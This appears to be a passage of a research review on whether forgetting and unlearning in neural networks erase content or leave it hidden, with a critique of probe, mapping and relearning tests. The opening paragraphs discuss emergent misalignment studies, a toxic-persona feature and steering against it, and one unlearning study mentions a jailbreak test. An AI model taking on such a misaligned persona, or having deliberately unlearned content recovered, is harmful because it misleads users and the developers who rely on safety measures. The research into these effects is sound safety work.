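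A feature may be able to cause a behaviour without being its usual cause, even if steering uses a normal pathway. Engram research faces the same problem, because cells that can trigger recall may not take part in it naturally. A similar problem arises in stitching, where *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a trained connecting layer can rely on cues that neither original network used.

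Steering away from the toxic persona also suppresses misalignment in models that already have it. This is evidence that the feature is necessary for misalignment, but an intervention may stop a behaviour without removing its cause. Subtracting a large multiple of a direction may do more than remove the feature. Vetter and colleagues found that steering away from the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably suppress it. Strengthening a different kind of feature can also reduce misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant describing its role cut misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

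In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) instead tested whether a persona subspace was necessary for misalignment to develop during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found the subspace by comparing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations on the same response when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace's activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

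Removing the subspace during training is better evidence that broad misalignment requires it than steering a finished model is. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which may be why the broad misalignment disappeared. Nadaf studied only one model, and it had already been through post-training, so the subspace may not have formed during pretraining.

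A gentler test would reset the toxic persona feature in the misaligned model to the activation it had in the original model on the same tokens, without pushing it any lower. If the misalignment disappeared, that would show it depended on the feature's actual increase in activation. If it remained, other changes in the model would be enough to sustain it.

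## Telling lost content from content that is no longer reached

When a model stops showing something it knew, the content may be gone. It may also have moved to another direction, or stayed in place while later layers stopped reading it. Silent engrams pose the same problem in animals. In networks, researchers have four main tests for telling these cases apart:

1. Fit a fresh probe to the model's frozen activations.
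2. Train a new output layer and leave the rest of the network as it is.
3. Fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, then apply the old features.
4. Retrain the whole model briefly and measure how fast the content returns.

These tests usually involve training on examples of the missing content, and that training may explain part of a success. The most important control is therefore to run the same test on a model that never learned the content. If that model also passes, the test hasn't shown that any of the content survived.

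### A network at zero accuracy

In continual learning, one network is trained on a series of tasks, and it often suffers a sharp loss of the earlier ones, called catastrophic forgetting. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, without protecting earlier tasks. After the tenth task, accuracy on the first had fallen from 54.8% to zero. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer on images from the first task. Accuracy rose to 41.5%, or 75.7% of the original figure.

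They also fitted fresh probes for the first task at four depths:

| Block of layers | Probe accuracy after task 1 | Probe accuracy after task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 46.8% |

The damage was mostly in the last block and the output layer. The main directions of activity had rotated by 79 degrees on average, so a frozen probe would probably have failed even though a fresh one worked.

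Guessing on a ten-class task would give 10%, so a score of zero suggests that the output layer covered the classes of all ten tasks and always predicted a recent one. A new layer trained only on the first task can't predict those recent classes, so some of the recovery may come from excluding them. The percentage recovered also depends on how researchers train the new layer. The fresh probe in block 4 reached 46.8%, which would be 85% of the original accuracy.

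Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access. But they didn't test a network trained only on the other nine tasks. Such a network would learn a lot about edges, textures and shapes from ninety classes of photographs, and those features would help a new output layer recognise ten more classes. The probe on block 1 scored higher than the original network, 66.7% to 54.8%, so a new classifier can do well on this task without features from the network's later layers. The experiment shows that the network was still useful for the first task, but not that it still held what it had learned from that task.

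They also tried to restore the task by adding back the weight changes from learning it, but accuracy stayed near chance.

### Mapping new activations back to old features

A more specific test uses a linear map to check whether particular features return. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a network's activations just after it learned a task, then froze the SAE. After the network had learned further tasks, they used the old task's training images to fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, like the map Dingeto used to realign old probes. They then applied the map to activations from test images and fed the result to the frozen SAE. They counted a feature as recovered if it was inactive without the map but active with it. If it stayed inactive, they checked whether a new classifier could predict from the current activations when the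 feature used to fire. They called the feature lost only if the classifier failed completely.

The experiment compared four ways of training a ResNet-18. Plain training does nothing to prevent forgetting. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs while it learns the new task. Dark Experience Replay++ (DER++) stores some old examples, together with the network's outputs for them, and mixes them into later training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes each.

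| Method | Task 1 before task 2 | Task 1 after task 2 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |

With all four methods, the map restored most of the accuracy that old probes had lost and many features that had seemed deleted. With LwF, on 40 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, almost no features were missing after the map. With the other three methods, the map did not fully restore accuracy. A small nonlinear map did no better overall and at best recovered one to three more features, so the missing part wasn't just distorted in a way that such a map could undo.

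Over ten tasks, the map kept restoring nearly the same accuracy under LwF but restored less and less under the other methods. Some content may have been erased, or the activations may have changed in ways that neither map could reverse.

Filus and colleagues found no features that met their definition of lost, but this is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because the definition requires an F1 score of zero. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If a feature fires on 10% of images, a classifier that guesses "active" at random half the time scores 0.17, which is enough for the feature to count as decodable. One of the weaker features they describe scored 0.28.

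The map has the same problem as the new output layer. It learns from pairs of old and new activations, so it may rebuild an old feature from general visual information that any good network would have. The missing control is a map fitted to a network that never learned the task.

Masip and colleagues avoided this by building an output layer without training it. Using a crosscoder, they followed features in a vision transformer as it learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes. For each task, they combined the current decoder vectors of its important features, weighted by how important each had been when the network learned the task. If the features had only rotated away from the directions the original output layer read, the new layer should have restored accuracy. It restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped with the others. The features' decoder vectors had also become shorter,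 but they overlapped about as much as before. Masip and colleagues therefore think that this fading caused most of the accuracy loss, though they call the result preliminary. In a variant where one output layer had to choose among the classes of all tasks, features overlapped more.

This is consistent with the ResNet result. A trained output layer can use any information left in the network, including information the original classifier didn't use, but a layer built from old features works only if those features still carry enough information for the task. A network may therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

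### Facts that disappear and come back

Some forgetting reverses itself while training continues. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, with facts such as their employer and birthplace. They split the possible answers for each type of fact in half. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the second. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half, without repeating any old facts.

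In a transformer with MLP layers, recall of group A fell from almost perfect to 53% after 30 steps, recovered to 93%, and then slowly declined to 75%. Recall of group B hardly changed during the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of group A didn't collapse and was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

A model can stop recalling a fact without losing it. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5, another answer from the same half of the answers scores 3, and the best answer from the other half scores 2. If fine-tuning raises every score in the other half by 4, the model gives a wrong answer, which now scores 6. The right answer still outscores the other one in its own half, 5 to 3, and if the increase later shrinks to 2, it scores highest overall again, 5 to 4. In a version of the transformer without MLP layers, recall of group A fell to 12%, but the right answer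 still ranked first within its half for 86% of the facts.

Palit and colleagues explain the shift with a two-layer model of memory. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns a key into a hidden activation h. When the model trains on a set of new facts, an old fact's activation moves at the rate

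dh/dt = −average of (k_new · k_old) δ_new ≈ −α × average of δ_new

where δ_new is the error signal from a new fact. Early in fine-tuning, the error signals largely agree because every new answer lies in the same half. All the old activations therefore move together, and their positions relative to each other hardly change.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales activations to a standard size. Because the total size is fixed, a larger shared part shrinks the part that identifies each fact. This helps at first, because the model's predictions for the new people are wrong and the shrinking weakens them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared part starts to weaken correct answers. Training then reduces the shared part, and the old facts become readable again. When the researchers removed normalisation from the two-layer model,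 the old facts never came back.

The slow decline has a different cause. Each old fact also receives small changes of its own, which accumulate and don't reverse. In the transformer with MLP layers, subtracting the average change in the answer scores raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99% but didn't prevent the later decline.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. One run taught it random facts about invented people, and another taught it the manufacturers of real products. At each checkpoint, they took the change in every weight matrix and removed its single strongest direction. (Formally, they subtracted the top component of its singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into parts ordered by size.)

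| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on old facts. The researchers calculated the edit from the weights alone, without any examples of the old facts, so it can't have taught the model the answers. The edit is therefore stronger evidence that the old facts survived than a probe or a new output layer can give.

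The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, so the edit might simply have undone part of the fine-tuning. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with earlier, unedited checkpoints that recalled as many of the new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited checkpoint recalled 73%.

Recall recovered by itself only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful for the new facts and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the experiments used only one pretrained model.

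Temporary forgetting can mislead any study that compares only two checkpoints, because the second may fall where recall of the old material is lowest. In the transformer without MLP layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved this low point from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled 36–44% of the new facts there. It is therefore safer to choose checkpoints by how much new material the model has learned than by step count.

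### Deliberate unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as private or dangerous information. They usually judge success by the model's outputs, but information can remain in the activations without affecting the outputs. Suppose the output layer multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W, and z is a nonzero vector with Wz = 0. Adding z to the activation for every picture of an airplane leaves all the outputs unchanged, because W(h + z) = Wh, but a probe that reads along z could still find the airplanes.

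Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use this argument and then test real methods. They removed the airplane class from ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with networks retrained without any of CIFAR-10's airplane pictures, the control that the continual-learning studies lacked. To look for what was left of the class, they froze each network and trained a new probe on all ten classes.

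| Network | Own accuracy on airplanes | Fresh probe on airplanes | Own accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 96.9% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.9% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.4% |

The retrained network provides a baseline for the probe results because it had never learned the airplane class. A probe on its features still recognised 45% of airplanes, so SCRUB's 46% isn't evidence that half of what the network had learned about the class survived. For the other four methods, probes recognised well over 45%, so those networks still held information about airplanes that the retrained network lacked.

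SCRUB passed the probe test but failed a different one. Yong and colleagues measured how closely two networks agree on which pairs of airplane pictures are similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks retrained with different seeds scored about 0.80 with each other on average, but the SCRUB network scored only 0.52 with them. This shows that the SCRUB network differs from a retrained one, but it doesn't show that it still contains information about airplanes. Another method, UNSIR, scored 0.02, mainly because it had severely damaged the network.

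In language models, the usual evidence that unlearning failed is that brief retraining reverses it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Yi-6B, an open language model, to forget batches of research abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds. They used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at the chosen text. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 0%, and brief retraining on the same text restored it to 78.2%.

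Four milder methods all left accuracy at 0.03% or less: reworded prompts, a jailbreak, five examples in the prompt, and quantisation to four bits. Xu and colleagues then compared different kinds of retraining text, measuring the amount used as a percentage of the amount the model was meant to forget.

| Amount of text | Forgotten text | Text the model should have kept | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
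| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The last column is the most informative, because retraining on unrelated text can't teach a model the unlearned abstracts. Even so, it doesn't prove that Yi-6B had retained them. A good language model can partly predict abstracts and code it has never seen. The unlearning had also damaged far more than its target. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the text the model should have kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, then returned to 65.0% after retraining. Retraining may therefore mainly have repaired the model's general ability to predict text. Testing a model that had never seen the unlearned material would show how much of the original 78.9% depended on memory.

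Failure to recover is just as hard to interpret. With a learning rate several times higher, retraining on the forgotten text raised accuracy only from 0% to 2.1%. But accuracy on the text to be kept was also just 1.8%, so the model was too damaged to show whether it had lost that specific content. A more selective method cut accuracy on the target from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the text to be kept was 53.5% at that point, down from 65.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". They are right to be cautious, because they didn't retrain this model on any of the forgotten text.

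They also found that the distance the activations moved during unlearning helped predict whether a model would recover, though the distances aren't comparable between models. Qwen3-14B recovered after a shift of 40 on their measure, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct didn't recover after a shift of 34.

### When is fast relearning evidence?

Psychologists have measured savings, the effort spared when someone relearns forgotten material, since Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885. For a network, we can define it as

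savings = (control's training time − forgetful model's training time) / control's training time

where the control never learned the material. Yong and colleagues trained their networks again on just five airplane pictures and counted the epochs (passes through those pictures) until they recognised 90% of airplanes in a test set.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
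|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without airplanes | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Counting only the successful runs, savings were about a third for SSD and two-thirds for POUR-D. Both networks also kept most of their accuracy on other classes, so they were distinguishing airplanes from those classes. SCRUB's network reached the target fastest, but it no longer recognised any other class and may have labelled every picture an airplane. It would have looked like the clearest case of surviving content in a relearning test that measured only the recovered class.

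Relearning speed can also conflict with probe results. Fresh probes recognised 75% of airplanes in Amnesiac's network, but the network never relearned the class. Speed depends partly on how easily training can change the weights from their current values, and unlearning can make that harder or easier without changing what the network represents.

Fast relearning is not reliable evidence that a language model retained the original content, mainly because related skills can also speed up learning. A model that has forgotten a list of capitals may still retain the concept of a capital, the form of questions about capitals, and the kind of name that answers them. It would then learn any capital quickly, including one that was never in its training data.

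We can separate this skill from memory by training the same model on forgotten facts and on new facts of the same form. Suppose an inexperienced model needs 50 steps to learn a capital, while a model that once knew a list of capitals needs 20 steps to relearn a forgotten one and 30 to learn a new one. The second model saves 30 steps on the forgotten capital, but it would save 20 of those on any capital. Only the other 10 are evidence that something about that particular fact survived. The new facts must be as hard as the forgotten ones and as common in earlier training, or the difference could come from the choice of facts.

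Another control is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test the others. This works best if the answers are arbitrary, because then learning one fact can't help the model work out another. In the two-layer simulation by Palit and colleagues, which used random answers, repeating 16 of the 128 old facts during fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%. The 16 facts contained no information about the other 112, so the model must still have stored many of those. Repetition helped much less against the slow decline, raising final recall only from 54% to 62%.

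### Does it help to hold features in place?

If forgetting happens because features change direction, weaken or are no longer read correctly by later layers, an obvious remedy is to prevent these changes. Masip and colleagues propose protecting the features that matter most for old tasks, or keeping them aligned with the layers that read them. They also suggest training an SAE alongside the model so that researchers could monitor and protect features as the model learns. They haven't tested these ideas, and their theory shows why protection could interfere with learning a new task. The features under most pressure to change are those that the new task activates but needs to use differently, so freezing them to protect the old task would prevent the changes that the new task requires.

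The edits to OLMo's weights showed a similar trade-off, because the direction that hid old facts had also helped the model learn new ones.

Preventing the shift during training may not bring a lasting benefit either. In the two-layer simulation, Palit and colleagues blocked changes along the shared direction at every step. This prevented the temporary collapse in recall of the old facts, and the model still learned the new ones. But it did not prevent the permanent loss. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the blocking.

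The comparison of training methods by Filus and colleagues comes closest here to testing whether stable features go with better continual learning. Over ten tasks, LwF preserved features best, but DER++ had the highest overall accuracy, even though more of its old features became inactive over time and a linear map recovered fewer of them. A network can evidently keep performing old tasks well while its features drift, provided that training also updates the layers that use them. Replaying old examples does this directly, since it penalises changes only when they spoil the old answers.

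EWC, which holds important weights in place, did worst on both CIFAR-10 tasks. Its network scored only 72.3% on the first task, before it had any earlier learning to protect, so its training settings were probably poor and the result isn't a fair test of holding weights in place. LwF did much better by holding outputs steady, which also left most of the old features recoverable.

Some drift may be useful. In Trivedi and Melwani's network, probes for the first task worked slightly better on the first two blocks after nine more tasks than they had at the start. Masip and colleagues found that features in earlier layers of their vision transformer became stronger and gained capacity as it learned. Freezing those layers after the first task would have prevented these gains.

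A fair test of feature protection would train the same network with and without it, and compare accuracy on old tasks at points where both versions had learned the new task equally well. Otherwise, a method could appear to prevent forgetting only because it kept the network from learning the new task.
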